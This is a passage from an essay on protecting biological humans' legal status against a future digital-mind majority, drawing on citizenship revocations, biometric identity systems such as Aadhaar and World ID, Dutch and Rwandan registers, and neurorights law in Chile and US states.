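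The court ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely, prosecute those responsible and pay compensation, which the court will set later. The judgment is binding, but if Myanmar disobeys, the court can only report it to the UN Security Council. Myanmar's government would also struggle to arrange a return, because a rival ethnic force, the Arakan Army, has taken most of Rakhine since 2023.

A right to return is worth much less to people who come back as foreigners. The Arakan Rohingya National Organisation (2026), a political group, therefore asks for restored citizenship and for recognition as an indigenous people of Arakan. Restoring citizenship first would be safer, because recognition would add the Rohingya to a list that a later government could shorten, and would leave in place a law that makes most people's citizenship depend on their ethnic group.

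### Why only one repair lasted

| | United States | Dominican Republic | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | Birth in the country for free people, though southern states excluded Black people | Birth in the country, except to diplomats or people in transit | Membership of an indigenous group, or a family settled for two generations |
| Change | A court's reading of an undefined word | A court's new reading of an exception, applied back to 1929 | A new statute, followed by the replacement of identity cards |
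| Who made it | Supreme Court, 1857 | Constitutional Court, 2013, after the legislature and electoral board | Ne Win's government, 1982, and later officials |
| People affected | About 488,000 free and nearly 4 million enslaved | Probably well over 100,000 | More than a million |
| Proof demanded | None, because ancestry alone excluded | A parent's legal residence at the time of birth | The group's presence before 1823, or the family's before 1948 |
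| Remedy | Constitutional amendment, 1868 | Partial restoration by statute, 2014 | None for citizenship; return and compensation ordered in 2026 |

Entrenchment did not protect people's citizenship in the United States in 1857 or in the Dominican Republic in 2013, because the highest court changed the meaning of the words and no higher national court could correct it. Non-loss rules failed in the Dominican Republic and Myanmar because they protected only people who were citizens and let officials or judges decide who had been one. A stronger rule would protect anyone the state had treated as a citizen, for instance by issuing them a passport or letting them vote, even if the state later concluded that it had been wrong to do so.

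International courts were right about both the Dominican Republic and Myanmar but could not enforce their rulings. The conventions on statelessness did not help either, because neither country has joined them. The Dominican Republic signed the 1961 convention but never ratified it.

The Fourteenth Amendment is the only one of these repairs that has lasted. It is part of the Constitution, whereas Law 169-14 is a statute that any later congress can change. The amendment also rejected the reasoning behind the exclusion, while Law 169-14 accepted the court's claim that these people had not been entitled to nationality and granted it to some of them as a concession. The amendment's test is easy to apply, because nothing a person or their parents do later can change where that person was born.

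Opponents of birthright citizenship tried to reinterpret the Fourteenth Amendment's one qualifying phrase, "subject to the jurisdiction thereof," in the 1890s and again in 2025, much as "in transit" was reinterpreted in the Dominican Republic. Opponents of a legal definition of biological humans would probably attack its qualifying phrases too. For example, an exception for bodies that a digital mind controls might seem harmless until a court decided that it had always covered people with brain implants.

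The amendment also required circumstances that a threatened minority cannot count on. The side that supported Black citizenship had just won a war, and Congress made most of the defeated states ratify the amendment before they could regain their seats in Congress. Biological humans who lost their status under a digital majority would have to persuade that majority to restore it.

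## Proving biological status: registers and biometrics

Many Rohingya lost their citizenship in practice when officials replaced the papers that proved it. Biological humans would face the same danger however well a constitution defined them, because someone would still have to check who fits the definition. Registers and body scans could help with that check, but they could also give a hostile majority a list of people to harm.

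### What a person would have to prove

A claimant would have to prove that they are alive, that they are one individual who has not already claimed under another name, and that they are biologically human. Even being alive can be hard to prove. Lal Bihari, an Indian farmer, remained officially dead from 1975 to 1994 because relatives who wanted his land had bribed an official to record his death. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for AI agents that outlive their owners, leaves open who may declare an owner dead and how a computer network could tell that an owner is human.

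| Instrument | Alive now? | One individual? | Biologically human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth record | No | Only if nobody else is using it | Names human parents, if the entry is true |
| Iris or fingerprint scan | Yes, if the scanner detects fakes | Yes, within its error rate | Only that the eye or finger looks human |
| Genetic test | No, because dead or cultured cells pass | Not for identical twins or clones | Yes, for the cells in the sample |
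| Brain imaging | Yes | Not reliably | Shows living tissue and most implants |
| In-person check | Yes | No | Only by appearance |

A birth record describes a baby, so an adult who presents one still has to show that they were that baby. Many people have no record. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five were unregistered.

Iris patterns form before birth and differ even between identical twins, so an iris scanner would correctly count five re-embodied uploads of one woman as five individuals, but it would not detect that they shared her memories. A genetic test could not tell the five apart, and it would also accept a dish of HeLa cells as human.

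None of these instruments reveals who or what directs a body. A body that a digital mind runs remotely through a brain implant still has its own irises, human DNA and a living brain. A brain scan would probably find the implant, but a paralysed patient might have the same model. Officials could put the claimant in a room that blocks radio signals and see whether they kept talking. A digital mind might get around this by loading a simple program onto the implant to answer for a few minutes. The test would also silence patients whose speech implants depend on an outside computer, and it could kill someone whose artificial brain parts run on a distant machine.

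### How small error rates add up

A biometric scanner scores how similar two scans are and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine people.

Suppose all eight billion people take a test once, and it wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine people:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 people excluded

Suppose also that the test accepts one impostor in a million, and that impostors make a trillion attempts:

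1,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 impostors admitted

Eight billion digital minds could make a trillion attempts with only 125 each. There would be far fewer attempts if each one required a living body at an office.

The million impostors would make up about 0.01% of the class, too few to decide most votes, while the eight million people would lose every right that depended on the test. A test for basic rights should therefore have a low threshold, even though more impostors would pass. A stricter test might be acceptable for voting, where a wrong rejection does much less harm.

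Repeated testing increases the risk of wrongly rejecting someone. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrong rejection and errors were independent, a person tested every month for 80 years would have about a 62% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once (1 − 0.999⁹⁶⁰). In reality, errors fall repeatedly on the same people, because manual labour and age wear down fingerprints and some people are born without irises. Letting them try again would not help much.

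Checking that someone has not enrolled before is harder than confirming who they are, because the system has to compare them with everyone on the register. With a false match rate of one in a million, each newcomer to a register of eight billion would match about 8,000 strangers. To flag only one newcomer in a hundred wrongly, the rate would have to be about one in 800 billion. Combining prints from all ten fingers with scans of both eyes lowers the error rate considerably, and India has tried this on a large scale.

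### Aadhaar and the people it turned away

Aadhaar, India's identity system, has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers since 2010. It normally records ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph. In 2012, when the register held 84 million people, the agency that runs Aadhaar reported that the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates. If that rate grew in proportion to the register, it would reach about 5% at eight billion people.

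India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, does not collect fingerprints or iris scans from children under five, because their biometrics are not yet reliable enough. A register of biological humans would have to rely on birth records for these children. An Aadhaar number shows that someone enrolled as a resident but does not prove citizenship, so even this system depends on other documents to establish who is a citizen.

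The best evidence on what happens when people need a fingerprint scan to get something essential comes from Indian shops that sell subsidised grain. A member of the household puts a finger on a reader, which checks the print against the central database over the internet. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 cited estimates that authentication failed 49% of the time in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan and 6% in Gujarat. In 2018 the agency that runs the database told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of attempts to authenticate for government services failed.

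A failed fingerprint check does not always mean a lost benefit, because people can try another finger or come back another day. Jean Drèze, Nazar Khalid, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi therefore asked households in Jharkhand whether they had received their grain. *Aadhaar and Food Security in Jharkhand* (2017) reported that about 20% of households received no grain in a given month in villages where authentication was compulsory, compared with 4% where it was not. The two groups of villages may have differed in other ways.

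Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar avoided this problem with a randomised trial in the same state, in areas where about 15 million people received grain. Compulsory authentication alone did not measurably reduce theft, but it cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration account. The government later began supplying shops according to their authenticated sales. Theft then fell substantially, but the researchers estimate that 1.5 to 2 million genuine recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

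The stricter system did catch thieves, but many of the people it excluded had good fingerprints and were missing a link between two databases or an internet connection. Laboratory error rates don't include such failures. India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare in 2018 and said that nobody should lose a benefit because authentication had failed. Rules in Jharkhand already allowed exceptions, but shopkeepers often did not apply them.

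### World ID

The company World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, has a narrower aim than Aadhaar. It tries to show that someone is human and has not enrolled before, without recording their name. Its camera, the Orb, photographs the person's irises and turns the images into a code, which the system compares with earlier users' codes.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, roughly 0.2% of humanity. Users can verify themselves with a selfie, an official identity document or an iris scan, and each business decides which it requires. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom and several financial firms adopted the system in October. Verified people on a Zoom call get a blue badge, but the badge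 would not show the other callers whether a digital mind was choosing the words.

According to Nusca, World's cryptography avoids a central database of individuals and encrypts the scans so that the company cannot read them. Before the company's planned return to Spain, however, the country's data protection agency warned of possible violations, though it did not find that the company had broken the law (AEPD, 2026). The agency noted that the iris code may well be biometric data in the legal sense, because it serves to check that a person is unique. It also doubted that users fully control data on their own phones if they can reach it only through the company's app. It wanted the company to consider alternatives without biometrics and to take account of the greater risk of central storage.

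Regulators and courts elsewhere have gone further:

- In Kenya, World registered more than 350,000 people within a week of its launch, in return for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings each, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya held that the collection was unlawful and that consent obtained this way was neither free nor informed. It ordered the destruction of the data.
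- The Philippine privacy commission ordered the company to stop collecting biometric data, as OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) records.
- Thailand's regulator ordered the deletion of 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, which also lists bans in Brazil and Indonesia.
- Colombia's order to close the operation became final in June 2026, as Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* explains.

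In Biometric Update's *World’s success in LatAm is based on dubious grounds*, Lucía Camacho of the group Derechos Digitales says that Latin American states have struggled to enforce orders against foreign companies.

If a payment of about fifty dollars makes consent doubtful, consent to a scan that someone's right to life depends on would be worthless. A constitution would have to limit what the state may collect, because requiring people's consent to biometric registration would not protect them.

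### Personhood credentials

In 2024 a group of researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations proposed a more general design. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe digital credentials that let someone show a website that they are a person and nothing more. One version would work like this:

1. The person gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that they are a real person. The issuer checks that it has not given them a credential before.
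2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person stores on their phone.
3. When a website asks, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the website that the person holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also produces a different pseudonym for each website. A website can therefore refuse a second account, but two websites cannot work out that they have the same visitor.

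The design assumes that AI systems cannot convincingly pass as people offline and cannot break strong cryptography. The first assumption holds for today's software, but it would fail for a remotely operated body, which could visit the office in person. An upload with a new body could also visit, though whether it counted as an impostor would depend on the legal definition.

Adler and colleagues accept that a holder might hand a verified account to an AI system, and that a hostile government might withhold credentials from dissidents. They also note that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Their main safeguard against abuse of power is several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential.

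This safeguard would also let one person hold several credentials. Someone with credentials from five issuers could cast five votes in an election, though the same duplication would be tolerable on a social network. A constitution could accept a credential from any issuer as proof of entitlement to basic rights, so that one honest issuer would be enough to protect somebody, but require a single issuer for each election.

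A November 2026 comparison of such systems describes personhood credentials as a framework that nobody has yet deployed. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes building something similar on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person would show their state identity data once to an issuer and receive a limited number of tokens. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it could not recognise them when a website received them. If each of n issuers gave out k tokens per period, one person could appear on a website as at most n × k visitors.

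Porcelli states that a token proves only that some person vouches for a visitor, who may be a program. The state could also stop any person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, though tokens already on their phone would work until the period ended.

The greatest weakness is probably that people can rent out their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, verified people with tests that everyone took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and some paid participants for access to their keys. Digital minds would not need to forge credentials if people rented theirs to them. If 1% of eight billion people did so, digital minds would control 80 million votes. Secret voting in person would make renting less attractive, because the renter could not check how the credential's owner had voted.

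### The Dutch population register

A register that works as intended can still harm the people listed in it. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers in Europe. Every municipality kept a card for each resident that recorded their religion. Jacobus Lentz, who headed the national inspectorate of these registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The Dutch government rejected it shortly before the German invasion of May 1940, but the occupiers adopted it.

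In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and about 140,000 of them counted as Jews under the German rules. Officials could compare the forms with the existing cards, and they later stamped a J on Jews' identity cards. City officials in Amsterdam used the data to draw a map with one dot for every ten Jews, and deportations began in July 1942.

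About 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, nearly three quarters of the country's Jews. The share was about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. At the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more people in the Netherlands would have survived.

The register can hardly explain all of that difference. The Germans also had Jews registered in Belgium and occupied France, where the Paris police kept a card file of about 150,000 people. France had not asked about religion in its general census since 1872, but many Jews there survived mainly because they could flee to the unoccupied south or because the French government became less willing to hand over its own citizens. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries in 2011, give more weight to the German police's tight control over deportations from the Netherlands. The deportations continued with few interruptions, while networks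 for hiding people developed late.

Marnix Croes found that survival rates also varied greatly within the Netherlands, between municipalities that all kept the same kind of register. He attributes part of the variation to how determinedly the local German police hunted for people in hiding. The register does help to explain the high national death rate, because it made it hard to avoid registration in 1941 or to live under a false identity afterwards. But no historian has been able to calculate how many deaths it caused.

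Members of the Dutch resistance thought population registers mattered. In March 1943 a group that included the artist Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen set fire to the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed about 15% of its records, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. About half of the deportations of Jews from the Netherlands had taken place before the fire. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central file of identity cards, killing about 60 people.

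### Identity cards in Rwanda

Identity cards can put people in danger, as the list did in the Dutch case. In the early 1930s the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda began issuing identity cards that classed each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Children took their father's classification. Rwanda kept the cards after independence. In 1990 the government announced that it would remove ethnicity from them, but it had not done so when the genocide began in April 1994.

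Over about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million Tutsi, and many estimates are considerably higher. At roadblocks, killers demanded identity cards, and a card marked "Tutsi" usually meant death. They often judged people without cards by their appearance. In the countryside, neighbours generally knew who was Tutsi without any document. The cards made it much harder for people to escape through places where nobody knew them, but they did not cause the genocide, which would probably have happened without them.

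*The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, places both cases in a wider survey of how governments used censuses, registers and similar systems against vulnerable groups, including Jews in several countries under Nazi control, Black South Africans under apartheid and Japanese Americans in 1942. In its 1939 census, Germany had recorded whether people's grandparents were Jewish. Most censuses never lead to persecution, and the survey can't be used to estimate how often population data does, because it collects only cases in which harm occurred.

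Seltzer and Anderson also warn that data without names can be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas, sometimes single city blocks, which helped the army plan their removal to camps. A digital majority might likewise need only a table of how many biological humans lived on each street to cut off their water. In later research, the two found that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, after Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records by statute in 1942. A digital majority could similarly repeal an ordinary privacy law covering a register of biological humans.

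### Doing without a central list

The most direct protection is for the state not to keep a list. An issuer could sign a credential, hand it over and keep no copy. But then it could not detect someone enrolling twice, replace a lost credential or cancel a stolen one.

World tries to keep the check for duplicates by splitting each iris code among several organisations, which compare codes jointly so that none of them can read a code alone. This protects the codes from a thief who breaks into one organisation, but not from a political majority that can order all of them to combine their parts. Placing some of the organisations abroad would help if the foreign states refused to cooperate.

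Elections can limit double voting without a central check. India and many other countries mark each voter's finger with ink that takes weeks to wear off, so officials need no biometric record of who has voted. The ink prevents most double voting by the same body, although some people manage to remove it. It does not show whether the voter was entitled to vote.

### Proving only membership

A zero-knowledge proof could show that someone belongs to the protected class without revealing their name, age or medical history. But officials could not link two uses of the same credential, so they would miss signs of misuse, such as the credential being used to vote in the morning and to sign contracts on another continent at noon.

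A proof that revealed only that its holder was a biological human would also offer no protection if biological humans were a persecuted minority, because membership is what a persecutor would want to know. The killers at Rwandan roadblocks did not need to know a Tutsi's name.

Cryptographers can reduce this danger with a proof that at least one of two statements is true, which doesn't reveal which one. A hospital could ask a visitor to prove that they are either a biological human or a digital mind with a right to treatment. This would work only where both groups had the right. Voting in a ballot reserved for biological humans would reveal that the voter was one, however good the cryptography was.

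### Destroying the records

A constitution could require officials to destroy scans and test results within days of a decision. Courts can also order destruction later, as a Kenyan court did in the case against World. The Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion of the data. But deletion is hard to verify, because a copy may survive on another computer. The Amsterdam attack also shows that destroying records achieves little once a persecution is well under way, so the rule would have to apply from the beginning.

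Destroying records also removes evidence that people may later need, as the Rohingya needed it after handing in their old cards. Under a safer version, the state would delete its own copy and leave each person with a signed certificate that no official could demand or confiscate. People would still lose certificates in fires and floods, and some would sell them. If the state also deleted the underlying scan, nobody could reopen a fraudulent approval.

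### Presuming that people are human

The strongest protection is to require no proof from most people. A constitution could presume that anyone with a living human body belongs to the protected class unless the state proves otherwise in court. Nazi Germany's ancestry rules instead placed the burden of proof on individuals.

If the state could challenge only one person in a thousand, eight million people would be tested instead of eight billion, and an error rate of 0.1% would wrongly exclude 8,000 people instead of eight million. Requiring more evidence than a failed scan should reduce the number of wrongful exclusions further.

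The presumption would let some impostors go unnoticed. It would cover remotely run bodies, and re-embodied uploads too if the definition excluded uploads. This matters little for the right to life, which a person whose body is hijacked should keep anyway. It matters more for reserved votes, although each impostor would need a body.

A hostile government might also challenge the status of only its opponents, or of everyone from one district. Selecting people at random would prevent this, but it would stop officials from pursuing a well-founded suspicion. Alternatively, a constitution could let officials choose whom to challenge, but make the state pay for both sides' lawyers and keep the person's status in force until the last appeal was over. But an impostor could then vote for years while the case continued.

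## Protecting the mind directly: neurorights law

Even if the law presumes that people are human, courts must still decide the cases that officials challenge. A constitution could make those cases matter less by protecting an interest instead of a class. If it banned reading or altering anybody's mind without permission, a court would mostly have to decide what the defendant had done, and the victim's biology would matter less. Such rights are called neurorights. Scholars proposed the best-known lists in 2017, and Chile and several US states have since written parts of them into law.

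### Two lists from 2017

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, pointed out that international declarations had dealt with genetics since the 1990s, while human rights law contained nothing specific about brain technology. They proposed four rights:

- Cognitive liberty, in the limited sense they adopt, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
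- Mental privacy protects the information that a device records from a brain, and also the brain activity it comes from, including activity the person cannot consciously control.
- Mental integrity forbids manipulating someone's neural signals without consent in a way that harms them.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity, habits of thought and preferences from changes that others make without consent, even if the changes do no harm.

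If a government adjusted people's implants to make them stop minding the loss of their vote, it would be hard to prove a violation of mental integrity, because they might be healthy and cheerful. But the change would clearly violate their psychological continuity.

Ienca and Andorno accept that these rights may have limits. They see good reasons to let a court order a painless brain scan of someone reasonably suspected of a serious crime. They also leave open whether a state might alter the personality of persistent violent offenders. A hostile majority that controlled the criminal law could exploit both exceptions.

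*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and colleagues, 2017), published in *Nature* the same year, raised concerns about privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. It recommended adding "neurorights" to human rights treaties and drafting a new convention to list prohibited acts. It also recommended limiting payments to people who share their neural data or let someone write activity into their brains, much as American law bans the sale of organs. Such a limit would prevent a majority from simply paying poor people to accept control of their minds.

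According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, the NeuroRights Foundation, which promotes this approach today, lists five rights: free will, mental privacy, personal identity, fair access to mental augmentation and protection from bias.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2020, five Chilean senators proposed a constitutional amendment to protect mental integrity from advances in neurotechnology, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). The final text, published in the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and physical and mental integrity. A statute must regulate how science and technology are used on people and especially protect "brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it".

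The amendment therefore leaves the details to ordinary legislation. A bill introduced in 2020 to supply them was still pending after the Supreme Court first ruled on the clause. Three researchers at the University of Chile had already questioned whether the country needed the amendment (Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák 2021, *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*).

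Guido Girardi, one of the five senators, tested the clause soon after leaving the Senate. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a headband from the San Francisco company Emotiv that measures the brain's electrical activity. He accepted Emotiv's terms and recorded his brain data. Because he had only the free licence, he could not export the recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. He asked the courts to order Emotiv to delete his data, change its privacy policy and stop selling the headband in Chile until it did.

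Emotiv replied that Girardi had consented and had never asked to withdraw his consent, and that the risks he described were hypothetical. It said its research used only anonymous data, which Chilean law treats as statistics. An appeal court rejected his claim in May 2023.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision in August. It held that research on a person requires their explicit consent to that particular purpose. Accepting a product's terms does not count as such consent, and a company cannot avoid the requirement by anonymising the data. The court added that brain activity had once been absolutely private, so the authorities had to examine a technology like this before anyone could sell it. The health regulator had reported that the headband needed no authorisation, while the customs service had found no sign of a required certificate.

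The court found violations of the rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and the health and customs authorities to assess the device, but it did not suspend sales or require the company to rewrite its privacy policy.

The judges reached this result without discussing who counts as human, and avoiding that question is the attraction of protecting an interest. But nobody disputed that Girardi was a person. The amendment protects *personas*, and Chile's Civil Code defines persons as all individuals of the human species. The protection of brain activity therefore still depends on being human, under a definition in an ordinary statute that a legislative majority could amend.

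### Neural data laws in six American states

Pluribus News (2026) counted five US states with neural data laws by mid-2026, and Delaware became the sixth in September. Most of these laws add neural data to the sensitive categories in an existing privacy statute. They mainly regulate companies, so they would do little to stop a government from scanning people's brains.

*The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four definitions. They differ partly in whether they include the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord).

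| State | In force | What counts as neural data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system | Applies only to data meant for identifying someone |
| California | January 2025 | The same | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same, plus data from neurotechnology or about the activity of neurons or glial cells, which support neurons | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
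| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of activity in the central nervous system | Leaves out peripheral nerves |

Victory argues that any such definition tends to cover too much or too little. Typing depends on nerve signals, so a broad definition might include every keystroke. A narrow one leaves out heart rate, breathing and speech, even though a company could infer the same emotions from them. Delaware's law, in force from January 2027, partly closes this gap. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, it also protects inferences from other data when somebody uses them to reveal a sensitive category.

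Vermont passed two laws in 2026 that protect the mind. Its general privacy act, which takes effect in 2028, lists neural data as sensitive, as McDermott's *Vermont passes consumer privacy bill* explains. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is much closer to the proposals of 2017. It recognises that "each individual" has six rights, including freedom of thought, mental privacy, and protection from unauthorised manipulation of "brain activity" and from unauthorised neurotechnological changes to "mental functions critical to personality".

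The Vermont act took effect on 18 May 2026 without defining any of these terms. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) noted in February that the bill would let individuals sue, but the final act has no such provision.

### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It opposes any coercion to use neurotechnology, including its use for social control, and requires its use at work to be strictly voluntary.

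UNESCO also recommends that states forbid direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Such a ban would help people whose employers or hospitals pressed them to replace their neurons. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it could influence later laws. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

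### Whether a machine part has brain activity

No court appears to have applied this wording to artificial brain parts. Most of it works well for the implant user. The neurons are alive, so their signals are brain activity, and a recording of them is information that comes from that activity. The wording is harder to apply to what happens inside the device. If somebody altered a speech implant's software, the patient's words would change although nobody had touched a neuron.

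Ienca and Andorno's definition of mental integrity requires direct manipulation of neural signals, so it might not cover tampering with an implant. Yet they list hijacking a brain-controlled wheelchair as an example of a threat. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) considers a broader approach, based on the thesis that things outside the brain can be part of someone's mind. On that view, tampering with the implant would interfere with the mind. But the same might be true of tampering with a phone, which would make the right very broad.

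How well neurorights law protects the woman with the gradually replaced brain depends largely on whether "brain" means an organ that does a certain job or a piece of living tissue. People call an artificial heart a heart, so a court could reasonably call her artificial brain a brain. If the court insisted on living tissue, she would lose more protection with each operation, and judges would again have to decide how much of a brain must be biological.

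Montana's law is especially risky for her because it defines neural activity as the activity of neurons or glial cells. Its broader wording about the nervous system might still apply because her spinal cord and the nerves in her limbs are alive, but those nerves and her spinal cord reveal little of what she thinks. Vermont's phrase "mental functions critical to personality" is much safer because it does not depend on what performs those functions.

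An upload's lawyer could argue that brain activity is a pattern, which a faithful emulation reproduces. An opponent could reply that the computer only calculates what a brain would do, as a weather model calculates a storm without producing rain. Even if the lawyer won that argument, the upload would still have to qualify as an "individual" in Vermont or a "consumer" in California, where "consumer" means a natural person who lives in the state.

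The wording could be used against the upload. A file made from a woman's brain is arguably "information that comes from" her brain activity. If she were alive, she might ask a court to delete the upload, as Girardi asked for his recordings to be deleted. Her right to mental privacy would then conflict with any right the upload had to exist, and a constitution that protected both would need a rule for which took priority.

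### Whether new rights are needed

The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz thinks legislatures should reject the proposed neurorights and that their supporters should stop lobbying for them. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he objects that the proposals encourage rights inflation, in which each right counts for less as more are added, and that they exaggerate how special the brain is. He would develop existing rights instead. But he cares about the same interests as the supporters of neurorights. In 2014 he and Reinhard Merkel argued that the law should explicitly recognize a right to mental integrity, which they thought it already implied.

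Neurorights law can build on substantial existing law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN's disability convention both explicitly protect mental integrity. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* describes the view that, in Europe, freedom of thought and the right to private life already protect people against brain-reading and brain intervention. But *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that the treaties do not define mental integrity and that courts have not clearly settled its scope.

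New neurorights could also weaken existing rights. Human rights law treats the freedom to hold a thought as absolute, whereas Ienca and Andorno would allow a warrant to override mental privacy in some cases. If courts treated compulsory brain scans only as a matter of mental privacy, a suspect might lose that absolute protection and have only a qualified right to refuse.

Ienca and Andorno answer the charge of rights inflation by arguing that a new right is justified if it addresses a serious threat to an important interest and is precise enough to create clear duties. They think the rights they propose pass this test. They also cite the right not to know one's own genetic information, a new right that emerged in response to genetics. Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021) likewise denies that neurorights merely repeat existing rights. *Neurorights* (2026), which compares reforms in the global south,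 reports an intermediate view that neurorights are existing human rights in a new form.

The Emotiv case helps the supporters only modestly. The court relied on the new amendment, but its reasoning about consent came mainly from an older statute on scientific research, and one of the two rights it found violated was the ordinary right to privacy.

A constitution that has to withstand a digital majority has another reason to keep the older wording, "freedom of thought". That right does not depend on neurons, so it would protect a person with an artificial brain without amendment. But it does not name particular acts, such as writing to an implant, and a hostile court could interpret it narrowly. The safest course is probably to keep the general right, add specific prohibitions, and state that the prohibitions do not limit the right.

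### Guarantees that still need a defined class

A right against interference with the mind would not weaken as more minds came to hold it, so biological humans could share it with digital minds and would not need to restrict who counts as biologically human. A digital majority would also have a reason to keep the right, since software is easier to copy and edit than a brain.

Such a right would protect the person inside a remotely run body, whether or not a court still considered them a biological human. It would forbid secret brain scans and limit officials' use of brain imaging to test who was human.

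But a majority could leave every brain alone and still take people's farmland for data centres, or outvote them on every law. Reserved votes, territory and a fixed share of public money would be diluted if anyone could claim them, so somebody still has to decide who qualifies. Basic needs are a partial exception, because a constitution could promise food, clean water and breathable air to any living human body that needs them, regardless of whose mind is in it. It would still have to define a human body, and the people who depended on the promise would need enough political power to enforce it.

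## Drafting the definition so that it resists manipulation

Reserving votes, land and money for a group requires a definition of who belongs to it. Drafters can start from the constitutions of Malaysia, India and Germany, which each define a protected group, and from the decades of argument in all three countries over who qualifies.

### Malaysia's definition of a Malay

Article 160 of Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay as someone who professes Islam, habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom. The person must also have had roots in Malaya or Singapore at independence in 1957, through their own birth or home there or a parent's birth there, or be the child of someone who qualifies. LoyarBurok's *“Malay” = “Muslim” in the Federal Constitution?* (2010) sets out the definition as a logical test in which a person must meet every condition. The definition therefore combines a descent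 test tied to a fixed date with tests of present conduct, which a person can later fail.

Article 153 of Malaysia's constitution requires the king to safeguard the "special position" of Malays and of the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, two states on Borneo. He reserves a share of federal government posts, scholarships, university places and business licences for them. Malays make up more than half of the population, so Malaysia is a better guide to how the people covered by a definition use it than to how a minority can rely on one.

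The privileges are harder to amend than the definition. According to Constitute Project's *Malaysia 1957 (rev. 2007)*, most amendments need the votes of two thirds of all members of each house of Parliament. Changing Article 153 also requires the consent of the Conference of Rulers, which consists mainly of hereditary Malay rulers. Article 160 is not on the list of provisions that need this consent. So Parliament could apparently leave every privilege in place and change who counts as a Malay without asking the rulers, although the rulers could argue in court that this amounted to amending Article 153.

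The religious condition has caused the most bitter disputes. Since a person must profess Islam to count as Malay, leaving Islam should end that status, but courts have made leaving difficult. Lina Joy, a Malay woman who became a Christian, asked officials to remove the word "Islam" from her identity card. A lower court held that a Malay remains a Muslim until death. In 2007 the Federal Court ruled that, before changing the card, officials could demand a certificate from an Islamic court that she had left the faith.

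People also still ask who can become a bumiputera, a member of Malaysia's official category for Malays and other indigenous peoples. In October 2026 the MP for Labis asked whether a foreigner becomes one by marrying a Malay, according to Malaysiakini's *Does a foreigner gain bumiputera status by marrying a Malay* (2026). Article 160 of the constitution gives a foreign spouse no way to qualify, but the word "bumiputera" does not appear in the constitution, which leaves officials more room to decide.

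### India's lists of castes and tribes

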